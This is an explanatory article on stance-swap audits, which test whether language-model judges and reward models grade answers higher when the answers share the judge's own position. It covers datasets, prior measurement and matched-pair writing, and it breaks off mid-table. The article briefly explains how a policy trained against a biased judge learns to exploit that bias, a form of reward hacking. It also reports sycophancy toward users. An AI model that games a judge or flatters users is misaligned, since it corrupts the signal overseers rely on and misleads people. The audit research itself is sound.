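# Stance-swap audits of language-model judges

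## What a stance-swap audit measures

A stance-swap audit is a test for language models that grade text. The auditor gives the model two answers to the same question that differ only in the position they take, and measures the gap between their grades. Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers for entering its centre, and an auditor writes two memos to the mayor, one recommending the charge and one recommending against it. Each memo has five paragraphs, cites two studies of similar size, gives one cost estimate and concedes one point to the other side. The auditor tells the model to rate the reasoning from 1 to 10 and ignore the recommendation. The model gives the memo for the charge an 8 and the memo against it a 6.

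Nothing in the instructions accounts for those two points. Training may have left the model with a preference for congestion charges, which may have affected a grade meant for reasoning. The auditor may have written the second memo slightly worse without noticing, or the same model might have given both memos a 7 on another run. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single pair, so an audit repeats the comparison over many questions and checks whether the model keeps giving the higher grade to the answer that shares its own position.

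### Judges and reward models

Developers use language models for a great deal of grading because human graders are slow and expensive. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, describes such a judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), that takes n candidate texts and returns a result. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a single candidate, such as a memo, and returns a result such as a number. In pairwise scoring, it reads two candidates together and usually picks one. The judge's instructions often include a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for a high mark.

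A lean appears in pointwise scoring as a gap in points, like the 8 and the 6, and in pairwise scoring as a win rate above 50% for the memo the judge agrees with. Because pairwise scoring forces a choice, it can reveal a lean too small to change a whole-number score, but the order of the two memos can also affect the choice.

Developers train a reward model to output one number for an answer, then use that number to train another model. The word "judge" covers reward models here unless the difference matters, as it does for some bias tests. As *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out, a reward model typically scores each response independently, which rules out five of the nine tests in CALM, a set of bias tests for judges, because those five reorder the responses or refer to them by label. A stance swap needs only a score for each answer, so it also works on reward models.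 However, many reward models take no written rubric, so the auditor has to infer from the model's intended use what it should reward.

### How a score becomes a training signal

A judge's lean distorts rankings if the judge only ranks finished products, but it can spread to another model if the judge is used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and use its scores to steer training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes how developers increasingly replace or supplement those people with a judge. When the judge's preferences are the main training signal, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

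In each round of training, a model learning to write policy advice drafts several memos on the congestion charge, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring memos more likely. If the judge gives memos extra points for supporting the charge, the model will come to write more memos that support it, even if nobody instructs it to. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) classifies this kind of outcome as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's biases without improving its answers.

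A standard idealisation, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies to biased feedback, shows how much a gap could matter. Training seeks high reward r but pays a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from the original model. The best policy under that trade-off is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where π_ref is the original model, x the question, y an answer, and Z(x) a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Divide the probability of one memo by that of the other and Z(x) cancels. What remains is the original odds multiplied by exp(gap/λ). An adviser that began equally likely to write either memo would, with a reward gap of 2 and λ = 1, write the favoured one 88% of the time. With λ = 4 the figure is 62%. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the size of the effect in actual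 RLHF systems is, on the paper's own account, still unmeasured.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes answers that agree with the user, but its algebra holds for any division of answers into two groups. When the training pressure is mild, the group with the higher mean reward grows, and a stance-swap audit estimates this kind of gap in mean reward. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and a few anomalies among them can make the other group grow instead. An auditor of a reward model therefore has reason to look at the top of the score range as well as the average.

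There is some experimental evidence that the source of feedback affects the model trained on it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained initially identical models on feedback from two audiences, one heavily Democratic and the other heavily Republican. The models moved apart politically in all three model families, although individual answers did not always shift in the expected direction. Because the contrast between audiences was deliberately strong, the experiment is better evidence that feedback can have this effect than of how large the effect is in ordinary products. The choice of judge also matters, at least for skill. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained one small base model against different judges. The model's accuracy on 86 physics questions rose by 3 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and by 11 with GPT-4o-mini.

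However, a lean in the signal may not be uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preference data for a tendency to reward agreement with the user. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If judges' leans are similarly uneven, an audit of five questions on one topic could easily miss a lean or exaggerate it.

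### The stance effect

A *stance* is the position an answer takes on a question, such as for or against the charge. *Quality* is what the judge is supposed to rate under the rubric, here the soundness of the reasoning and the use of evidence. The *judge's prior* is the judge's own stance on the question, which the auditor measures separately from the scoring of answers.

Agreement with one wording of a statement is weak evidence of a judge's prior, because the judge may tend to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates this tendency from a model's default stance on a topic. A judge with this tendency might endorse "the city should introduce the charge" and, in a separate prompt, also endorse "the city should not introduce the charge".

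The *stance effect* is the average advantage that an answer gains by agreeing with the prior. For N questions, write aᵢ⁺ for the answer to question i that agrees with the judge's prior, aᵢ⁻ for the matched answer that disagrees, and s for the judge's score:

$$\text{stance effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s(a_i^{+}) - s(a_i^{-})\right]$$

A positive value means that the judge gives higher scores to memos that agree with its prior. The order of subtraction matters. Suppose a judge supports congestion charges and opposes rent control, and on both topics it gives an 8 to the memo it agrees with and a 6 to the other. Subtracting the "against" score from the "for" score gives gaps of +2 and −2, which average to zero. Subtracting the score of the memo that disagrees with the prior from the score of the one that agrees gives +2 on both topics. An auditor who wants to test for a particular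 political lean may still prefer a fixed axis, such as left against right.

The score gap measures bias toward a stance only if two conditions hold. First, the answers must match in quality. If the memo for the charge is better reasoned by an amount worth one point, only one of the two points in the example can come from its stance. Second, the rubric must not make the position part of the grade. A judge told to grade factual accuracy should mark down an answer whose position is false, and the resulting gap comes from following the rubric, not from bias.

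An extreme pair illustrates both conditions. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected model ratings of persuasiveness. The claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 got 1 out of 7, while the same sentence with "cannot" got 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence contains any argument. The difference in scores is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide whether a judge should be able to set aside the fact that the second claim is true.

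### Two tests that look similar

A source-swap test keeps the text identical and changes only the author it is credited to. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, each under ten attributions, for 192,000 ratings in all. These ratings measured agreement, not quality. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty an agreement score of 85% when the prompt credited it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt credited it to "a person from China". *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to peer review, submitting identical manuscripts to GPT-4o-mini under varying author names and universities. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar test on human reviewers and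 found that novices scored a paper 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale after a signal that another venue had rejected it.

A user-view test also keeps the text identical but changes the opinion that the user expresses about it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the researchers asked assistants to comment on a passage, added a line in which the user claimed to like or dislike it, and measured the mean difference in how positive the comments were. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a baseline assistant's feedback was more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when the user wrote "I really like" the text and in 2.2% when the user wrote "I really dislike" it, excluding ties. This is deference to the user, which a model can show whether or not it has a lean of its own. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) measures the two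 separately, using users who take a side to test for deference and a neutral user to find the model's own position.

Both of these tests keep the text the same word for word, so its quality stays the same too. A stance swap has to change the answer itself, which leaves open to dispute whether the quality has changed. The remedies also differ. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's news release on Germani and Spitale's study, recommends running an evaluation once with the source and once without. There is no comparable way to hide a memo's recommendation from the memo's grader.

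### Mahoney's experiment on journal referees

The design is much older than language models. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether referees judge a study's methods by its results. He sent a short manuscript about a made-up experiment to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology. The manuscript addressed what was then a disputed question, whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists firmly denied that it did.

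Every version had the same introduction and methods section. In one, the children who had received rewards did best at follow-up, as a behaviourist would hope. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves on the graph, so that the rewarded children did worst. Both results were equally clear-cut, so a general preference for clear findings can't explain a difference in how referees judged them. A third group of referees saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, which Mahoney interpreted in the discussion section as evidence for behaviourism in one version and against it in the other.

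Sixty-seven reviews came back. The table gives the mean ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Rating | Results favour behaviourism | Results oppose it | No results | Mixed results, favourable discussion | Mixed results, unfavourable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic relevance | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Data presentation | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
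| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The methods were identical, yet referees rated the methodology 1.8 points higher when the results suited behaviourism. Mahoney also got an unplanned finding from a typing error. The manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Among the 12 referees who saw favourable results, 25% (3) noticed the problem, compared with 71.4% (10) of the 14 who saw unfavourable results.

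The statistical evidence is weaker than the story suggests. The planned comparison on methodology was significant (t = 2.06, p < .05), but the test across all five groups was not (F = 1.35). The printed confidence intervals don't help, because each is centered on the t statistic instead of the difference in means. The rows are also not separate confirmations, because methodology ratings and recommendations correlated at .94 among referees who saw clear results. Referees also disagreed widely with one another, with an agreement coefficient of only .03 on methodology.

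In the last two columns, the data stayed equally ambiguous and only the author's conclusion changed, which is closer to swapping the recommendation in a memo. The ratings barely changed. The referees may have disliked the ambiguous data so much that the conclusion made little further difference. They may also have been reacting more to evidence against their view than to someone stating the opposite view. The two groups had 13 and 14 referees, too few to tell these explanations apart.

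Mahoney had to infer his referees' views from the journal they reviewed for, and each referee saw only one version. An auditor of a language model can measure the judge's prior views directly, and can submit both answers to the same judge in separate sessions, as many times as the budget allows, because the judge has no memory of earlier sessions. Howell and colleagues make the same point about audits that swap author names. The auditor still needs two versions that deserve the same grade, which is no easier than it was for Mahoney in 1977.

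### The order of work

The auditor first chooses the questions and the two positions on each, measures the judge's prior, and decides how large a stance effect would matter for the judge's intended use. The auditor then writes the matched answers and checks that they match. Next, the auditor runs the judge, repeating inputs and varying order and format, and estimates the stance effect with its uncertainty. The auditor needs this estimate before asking whether a gap reflects bias or knowledge that the judge was right to use. That question needs separate handling for advice whose quality depends partly on the position it takes. If the developers then change the judge or its instructions, the auditor repeats the test on new pairs of answers.

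## Choosing the questions and the opposing positions

An auditor first chooses what the answers will be about. Some questions, such as whether bleach cures COVID-19, have an answer that informed people accept. Others, such as whether a city should charge drivers, divide informed people. An auditor can also invent a subject, such as a person who never existed, so that there are no facts to check the answers against. The same two-point gap between the judge's scores for the two positions means something different in each case.

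When a question has a known answer, the judge's prior usually matches it, so the position that fits the prior is usually also the correct one. A score gap between the opposing positions is then evidence of bias only if the rubric does not reward accuracy, as might be the case for a judge that grades the structure of speeches in a debating class.

Contested questions suit most audits of judges that grade policy advice or argument. Neither answer is plainly false, so a gap between the judge's scores for the two positions is harder to attribute to the judge's knowledge. Knowledge could still explain the gap, though, because people can be evenly divided on a question even when the evidence favors one side.

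Using an invented subject prevents a judge's knowledge from affecting its scores, but it usually removes the judge's prior opinion too. An ordinary judge has no view about a made-up mayor, so neither answer can match its view. Zahraei and colleagues gave a model a view by training it on praise or criticism of a fictional person. Without such training, invented subjects are still useful as a control. If a judge scores "the mayor is honest" above "the mayor is dishonest" for a mayor who doesn't exist, it may simply favour kind statements, and the same habit could produce gaps on real questions. Inventing only a city's name achieves little, because a judge can still apply its view of congestion charges to a fictional city.

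### What existing sets contain

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the No-Consensus Benchmark, a set of roughly 900 questions with two possible answers each. The benchmark draws on 10 datasets in 7 categories: moral dilemmas, causal ambiguity, ambiguous inferences from text, unsolved scientific problems, personal taste, public controversies and social norms. The questions include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes.

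Where a dataset recorded how many people chose each answer, they generally dropped any question on which more than 70% chose the same one. They express the amount of disagreement as entropy. If a share p of people choose one answer, then

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. A 70/30 split has 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits, and a 90/10 split has 0.47. Entropy changes slowly near an even split, so a question can have "high entropy" even when more than two thirds of people agree on it. The percentage is easier to interpret.

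The number of raters behind the percentage also matters. The benchmark's moral and causal stories from a dataset called MoCa had 25 raters each. If 80% of the population agrees on a question, there is still about an 11% chance that 17 or fewer of 25 random raters will choose the majority answer, which would let the question pass the cut-off. With 100 raters, as for the text-inference questions, the chance of passing is about 1%.

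The larger problem for an auditor is that only four of the ten datasets come with a distribution of human answers. For most of the rest, Radharapu and colleagues treated a whole dataset as contested because of the kind of question it contains. As a result, the set includes "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" and a question about whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. A judge might score one side higher on either question because of evidence in its training data. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a given question belongs in the set. Some other items involve no position that anyone would defend. In one, the reader has to choose which of two events better explains why a man's rooster crows whenever it likes.

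The benchmark also doesn't include answers, so an auditor has to produce them. In their own experiments, Radharapu and colleagues had another instance of the judge's model write up to 100 words for each side. A model may argue better for the side it favours, so an auditor who reuses the questions should not assume that answers produced this way are equally good.

TwinViews-13k has the opposite strengths. To build it, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to generate 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic. An auditor can feed them to a reward model immediately. Some pairs are good opposites, such as calls for more business regulation to protect consumers and for less to promote innovation. In other pairs, a person could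 consistently agree with both statements. For example, one pair sets police reform to deal with racism and excessive force against giving the police more support and power.

Fulay and colleagues report telling the model to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. They checked the statements' political direction with Gemma-2B, a small language model, which gave the intended label an average probability of 0.81 for left statements and 0.65 for right statements. The right statements may be milder, or Gemma may be worse at classifying conservative views. Fulay and colleagues also noticed that some right-leaning statements were written in the left's style, such as one defending parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values. Such differences in strength or style would make the pairs uneven.

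The way the set was made limits it in two further ways. The same prompt was run in a loop, and many statements repeat a topic in slightly different words, so the 13,855 pairs contain far fewer independent questions. Each answer is also only about a sentence long, which gives a judge of reasoning almost nothing to grade.

ConvinceQA, the dataset that the bleach example comes from, does contain arguments. Zahraei and colleagues collected 27,756 of them on 1,263 claims, about 22 per claim. The claims include 473 that are subjective, 442 that are misinformation and 348 that are harmful, so 63% have one side that is false or objectionable. The misinformation and harmful claims suit an audit of whether a judge can disregard truth when its rubric requires it. An auditor interested in contested policy would want only the subjective claims.

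For the misinformation and harmful claims, a well-trained model also tends to reject the original and accept the version with "not" or "cannot". A judge with a mild preference for cautious or corrective wording would therefore produce the same gap as a judge that rewards agreement. An auditor can separate the two by adding claims whose original wording is true, such as "vaccines prevent measles". Access is also a practical obstacle, because Zahraei and colleagues release the full set only to people who have an institutional affiliation and sign a responsible-use agreement.

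None of these sets shows which topics will come up when a judge is deployed. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) started from 1.77 million opening prompts that people had sent to language models, filtered them to about 32,000 that touched on political issues, grouped similar prompts, and extracted 212 issues by hand. An auditor could do the same with the logs of the product under test, but would still have to turn subjects such as "the Yugoslav Wars" into questions with two sides. About 25 of the 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, where most developers would want a consistent stance and an even-handed score would be a fault.

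### Measuring the judge's prior on each question

Once the questions are fixed, the auditor needs to know which side of each one the judge favours. A single yes-or-no question is a poor test, because the reply also reflects any bias towards the word "yes" or the option printed first. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) instead has the model rate a course of action and its complement separately. The ratings come from 24 forms that vary the numeric scale (0–10 or 0–100), the scale's direction, the wording, and which pole of the judgment the question names. Each rating comes from a fresh session, so the model can't adjust one reply to fit another.

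Huang converts every rating to an acceptability between 0 and 1 and averages over the forms. The stance on question i is

$$\theta_i=\bar a_{\text{action},i}-\bar a_{\text{complement},i}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a judge's average acceptability is 0.75 for introducing the congestion charge and 0.45 for leaving the roads free. Its stance is 0.30 in favour of the charge. If the judge also tends to agree with whatever it reads, and this adds 0.1 to both ratings, the subtraction removes it. A judge that finds both courses highly acceptable gets a stance near zero, which is right, since it has little reason to prefer either.

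Logically equivalent forms don't give exactly the same stance estimates. Huang tested ten recent models in 23 configurations, and the spread across forms ranged from 0.10 to 0.21, with a median of 0.14. An auditor could reasonably treat any stance between −0.15 and 0.15 as showing no clear prior. As a check, Huang had models state their decisions in free text and used a separate model to classify them. Across the 21 configurations tested this way, the median correlation between these decisions and the graded stance was 0.87.

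The evidence comes from 20 well-known moral dilemmas, so an auditor who adapts the method to policy questions should repeat the free-text check. The scale is specific to each model, so a stance of 0.4 in one judge may not be as strong as 0.4 in another. The prior should come from the same model version and reasoning settings as the scores.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used a less demanding method. They asked four models each of 300 subjective questions five times, took the most common reply as the model's stance, and then reworded the question to check whether the stance stayed the same. They discarded a question if any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145. An auditor testing a single judge would probably keep more than half, but should expect to lose some.

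An auditor can legitimately drop questions on which the judge has no clear prior, because the decision doesn't depend on the scores. The result then applies only to questions on which the judge has a definite view. A few questions without a clear prior are still worth keeping. If the judge has no preference between two positions but scores one memo much higher, the auditor should reread the memos for a difference in quality.

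Most reward models can't answer questions about their views, and inferring those views from their scores would be circular. For a reward model, the auditor has to choose a fixed axis in advance, such as left versus right, and report the gap for each topic.

### Why a political label is not enough

Giving the judge a single political questionnaire would be quicker, but it would require assuming that a judge labelled "centre-left" favours the left answer on every question. Barmettler (2026) tested a similar assumption in Switzerland in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. Models answered a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates, then voted on 48 real referendums after reading a short official summary of each. Eight leading models gave usable results on both.

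The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums most models were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's left-right position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether its votes would be closer to those of the Social Democrats or the right-wing Swiss People's Party (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). There were only eight models, and their questionnaire positions were close together, so we can't rule out a moderate relationship. The change in which parties the models agreed with is stronger evidence, although some of that change may come from switching from a four-point scale to a yes-or-no vote.

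Two of the models tended to vote no, a habit that a left-right label would not describe. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, at similar rates when yes was the progressive choice (91%) and when it was the conservative one (94%). Mistral's model voted no on 83% of the proposals. If a judge's preferences resemble these votes, the judge will favor memos against change on every topic, so the auditor should include some questions where the left answer defends the status quo and others where it proposes a change.

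A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on only 50% of referendums, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4, so an audit of German memos needs a prior measured in German.

An auditor also cannot infer one model's prior from another's. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used neutrally worded prompts to ask models for their positions on 107 contentious issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. On 21 issues, including employer vaccine mandates and whether golf is a sport, every model tested on the full set was that one-sided. On others, such as school uniforms and the ethics of drone warfare, positions varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4 split evenly on whether Ronald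 Reagan was an effective president, while all the other models consistently said he was.

Claude Opus 4 also declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, but it refused far less often once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a judge will be neutral when it compares two memos, and the auditor should record the prior as unknown rather than zero.

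### Scoring by axis and scoring by prior

Suppose an auditor tests a judge on six topics, and the judge's prior leans left on three and right on the other three.

| Topic | Judge's prior | Left answer | Right answer | Left minus right | Prior-aligned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Left | 8 | 6 | +2 | +2 |
| Union bargaining rights | Left | 8 | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| Minimum wage rise | Left | 7 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
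| Rent control | Right | 5 | 7 | −2 | +2 |
| Wealth tax | Right | 6 | 7 | −1 | +1 |
| School vouchers | Right | 6 | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| **Average** | | **6.7** | **6.7** | **0** | **+1.7** |

The gaps cancel on a fixed axis, as they did earlier with congestion charges and rent control. Fulay and colleagues found something similar in real data, where reward models that leaned left overall still preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation.

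A simple model shows when the two methods can be told apart. Let β be the judge's general lean towards left answers, whatever its own stance, and δ its lean towards answers that agree with its prior. Set dᵢ to +1 if the prior on topic i is on the left and −1 if it's on the right. The left-minus-right gap is then β + δdᵢ. If the prior is on the left for a share q of the topics, the averages are

$$\text{axis average}=\beta+\delta(2q-1)$$

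$$\text{prior-aligned average}=\delta+\beta(2q-1)$$

When the judge's prior is on the left for half the topics (q = 0.5), the axis average is β and the prior-aligned average is δ. When the prior is on the left for 90% of topics, a judge that rewards only agreement with its own view (δ = 2, β = 0) gets an axis average of 1.6 and a prior-aligned average of 2. A judge that rewards the left regardless of its own view (β = 2, δ = 0) gets an axis average of 2 and a prior-aligned average of 1.6. With realistic noise, nobody could tell these judges apart. When q is 1, the two averages are identical.

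The auditor should look for topics where the judge departs from its usual side, and keep the mix as even as possible. For some judges, that will mean measuring the prior on a hundred questions to find twenty on the less common side. Both the left-right and the prior-aligned averages are worth reporting, because a newspaper using a judge to rank opinion pieces may care most about the left-right average, while a developer checking whether a judge can grade an argument it disagrees with needs the prior-aligned one.

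### Errors in selection

The easiest way to produce a false stance effect is to choose the topics after seeing the scores. Suppose a judge with no lean is tested on 40 topics, and chance differences between the memos produce gaps with a standard deviation of one point. The average gap over all 40 will be close to zero, but an auditor who reports only the ten topics with the largest gaps in favour of the prior will find an average of about 1.2 points. The same thing can happen gradually if the auditor drops a few topics that "didn't work" and rewrites a few others.

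A related error is to infer the judge's prior from the scores. If the auditor assumes the judge agrees with whichever memo scored higher, every gap becomes positive, and the same unbiased judge appears to show an effect of 0.8 points across all 40 topics. The auditor can prevent both errors by recording the topics, the positions and the measured priors before the judge scores any memos, and reporting every topic on the list.

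Strawman positions are harder to notice. Suppose the memo for the congestion charge proposes a modest fee with exemptions for disabled drivers, and the memo against it argues that a city should never charge anyone for using a road. A judge could reasonably score the second memo lower for defending a view few opponents of the charge hold. It's safer to take each position from people who hold it. The issues Triedman and Shmatikov used come with human-written arguments on both sides, and the Swiss booklets Barmettler used include the cases for and against each proposal. The auditor can also show each position to someone who supports it and ask whether they would sign it.

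One position can be more extreme than the other even when real people hold both. Banning cars from the centre is further from current policy than leaving the roads as they are, so a judge that marks down drastic proposals will penalise the ban regardless of any bias for or against cars. It helps to have the two memos change the same policy by a similar amount in opposite directions. For example, one could propose raising an existing £10 charge to £12 and the other cutting it to £8. This doesn't guarantee balance, because a £2 rise may be far less popular than a £2 cut. The auditor can ask several people from different political camps to rate how extreme each position is, without showing them the memos, and replace pairs whose ratings are far apart.

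## Writing answers that differ only in their position

For each question, the auditor needs two answers that take opposite sides and deserve the same grade. The auditor can get them in four ways: add or remove a negation, swap the subject of an otherwise unchanged sentence, write two full arguments from the same plan, or have a language model rewrite an existing answer to support the other side. Negations and subject swaps give a *minimal pair*, two answers that differ by one or a few words. Writing from a plan gives a *mirrored pair*, two full arguments with the same structure, length and standard of evidence. All four methods change something besides the stance.

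### Changing a few words

Adding "not" turns "The city should introduce the charge" into "The city should not introduce the charge". The two sentences are almost the same length, but one is a proposal and the other a refusal, so a judge that favors positive statements would score them differently whatever its stance on congestion charges. Using "adopt" and "reject" instead of "not" makes the tone a little more even. Negating a factual claim usually also changes whether it is true, as in the bleach example.

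A negated claim is also often weaker than the opposite claim. "The charge will cut traffic by 15%" is a precise forecast, but "The charge will not cut traffic by 15%" would be correct even if traffic fell by 14%, so a judge could reasonably find it less informative. The opposite forecast would be that traffic will stay the same.

Negation also fails when the answer contains reasons. If the memo reads "The city should not introduce the charge, because it would cut traffic and pay for new buses", the reasons support introducing the charge, and a judge that scores reasoning should mark the memo down.

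A subject swap avoids this problem because the same reasons apply to either subject. For example, "Bus lanes deserve the next £10 million, because they are quick to build and residents want them" becomes "Cycle lanes deserve the next £10 million", with the same reasons. Length, grammar, tone and hedging all stay the same. But if residents usually want one type of lane more than the other, the two answers may differ in accuracy, and the judge may be able to detect this.

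Swapping the subject can also change how familiar the answer is to the judge. If "landlords" replaces "nurses" in "Nurses deserve a tax cut, because they work long hours and the country relies on them", the judge has probably read many sentences like the original and few like the new one. The reasons also fit nurses better. Either difference could cause a gap between the scores. The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing reasons that suit both subjects, but swapping subjects only works for questions that compare two things of the same kind, such as two candidates or two building projects. It can't produce answers for and against a congestion charge.

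### Writing two arguments to one plan

For most policy questions, the auditor has to write two separate arguments. The auditor works from a plan of what each part of the answer does, and writes each part for both sides before starting the next.

| Part | For the charge | Against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The city should introduce the charge. | The city should reject the charge. |
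| Evidence | In a city of similar size, traffic in the centre fell by 12% in a year. | In a city of similar size, sales in central shops fell by 12% in a year. |
| Practical effect | Bus journeys would get faster, which matters most to people without cars. | Delivery costs would go up, which matters most to shops without savings. |
| Concession | Some low-paid drivers would struggle, and a discount would only partly help them. | Some streets would stay congested, and better buses would only partly clear them. |

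Both answers have 47 words, one statistic and one concession. However, a 12% fall in traffic may be a better reason to introduce the charge than a 12% fall in sales is to reject it. If the auditor invents the figures, the judge may know enough about real cities to find one of them implausible. If the auditor uses real studies, there may be better ones on one side than on the other. (Questions where the evidence makes a match impossible need a different method, described later.)

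Requiring both sides to use the same kind of argument doesn't necessarily help. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for both parties in 15 appeal cases that had divided the original judges, then had 20 model configurations decide the cases. A submission that relied mainly on the purpose of a law had about 35% lower odds of winning than one that relied mainly on its wording. As Suttle and Lillis point out, advocates may appeal to purpose because the wording is against them. In such cases, an auditor who made both sides argue from the wording would handicap one of them.

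The number of points also affects the choice, in a direction that depends on the judge. In the same experiment, one small Qwen model chose the submission with more arguments 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro with a small thinking budget did so 43% of the time. An extra point in the memos that agree with the judge could therefore make the judge falsely appear to favor or disfavor its own stance.

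Points are hard to count consistently. Two research assistants who counted the separate arguments in 50 of the submissions agreed on the number in only one, because one assistant consistently divided the text more finely. The plan should define what counts as a point, and the same person should count both sides.

### Rewriting an answer to the other side

An auditor who has real answers from the product under test can have a language model rewrite each one to take the opposite position. The pairs then keep the subject matter and much of the style of the answers the judge will evaluate in practice.

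The rewriter can change too little or too much. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from film reviews. One reviewer said he had given the worst of films a 2 instead of a 1 because he was a kind person. When OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the review to be positive, it called the film the best but kept the 2, so the review contradicted itself. In other reviews, it corrected spelling mistakes despite instructions to change only the attribute under study.

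Reversing an argument gives the rewriter more freedom than reversing a film review, because it has to replace the reasons. The rewriter may drop a statistic that it can't use to support the opposite position, or invent a new one. It may also add hedges such as "could" and "in some cases" when it argues for a position it would not otherwise take.

### Tight matching and realism

Short answers are easier to match, but like the one-sentence statements in TwinViews-13k, they contain too little reasoning to test a judge that grades it. Radharapu and colleagues tried replacing full answers with single words such as "yes" and "no", and GPT-4o gave both very low scores. A tie at the bottom of the scale is poor evidence that the judge is even-handed. Full arguments are closer to what the judge will grade in use, but each added sentence is another chance for the two sides to differ in quality.

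One compromise is to write one balanced analysis and change only the recommendation at the end, as in Mahoney's two mixed-results manuscripts. The evidence, length and tone stay almost identical, and the judge still has some reasoning to assess. But neither recommendation follows clearly from a balanced analysis, so the judge may mark both answers down.

It helps to use more than one method on the same questions. If minimal pairs and mirrored pairs both show a gap in favour of the judge's prior, uneven writing is a less likely explanation, because the minimal pairs contain hardly any writing. If only the mirrored pairs show a gap, the auditor should first reread them for a difference in quality. The judge might still be biased, since it may be unfair only when an answer contains an argument it can discount.

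### When a model writes both sides

Writing a hundred mirrored pairs by hand takes a long time, so an auditor will probably want a model to draft them. But some models can't reliably argue the side they are given. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, asked Vicuna 7B, a small open model, to argue against mandatory organ donation for a user with religious objections, and it argued that donation was good. Failures this obvious were uncommon in their tests even then, and an auditor today is more likely to find subtler ones, such as a longer concession on one side.

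The evidence is mixed on whether models write better arguments for the side they agree with. Carro and colleagues, whose method for measuring priors came up earlier, had their four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debate the 145 subjective questions they had kept. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then read the transcript and decided which position was right.

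In the debates where both sides wrote their turns at the same time, every model argued both positions on every question. Carro and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one for debates in which it defended its own view and one for debates in which it defended the opposite view. (Chess uses Elo ratings to predict who will win.) All four models had a higher rating when they defended their own view.

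They also compared the arguments directly. For each question and each model, they drew three arguments for the side the model held and three for the side it didn't, which gave 145 × 3 × 4 = 1,740 pairs. A different judge, GPT-5-chat, chose between the two arguments in each pair on four separate criteria, without being told which model had written them or which side that model held.

| Criterion | Argument chosen more often | p-value |
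|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the topic | Against the writer's prior | < 0.0001 |
| Clarity | Against the writer's prior | < 0.0001 |
| Use of evidence | Against the writer's prior | < 0.0001 |
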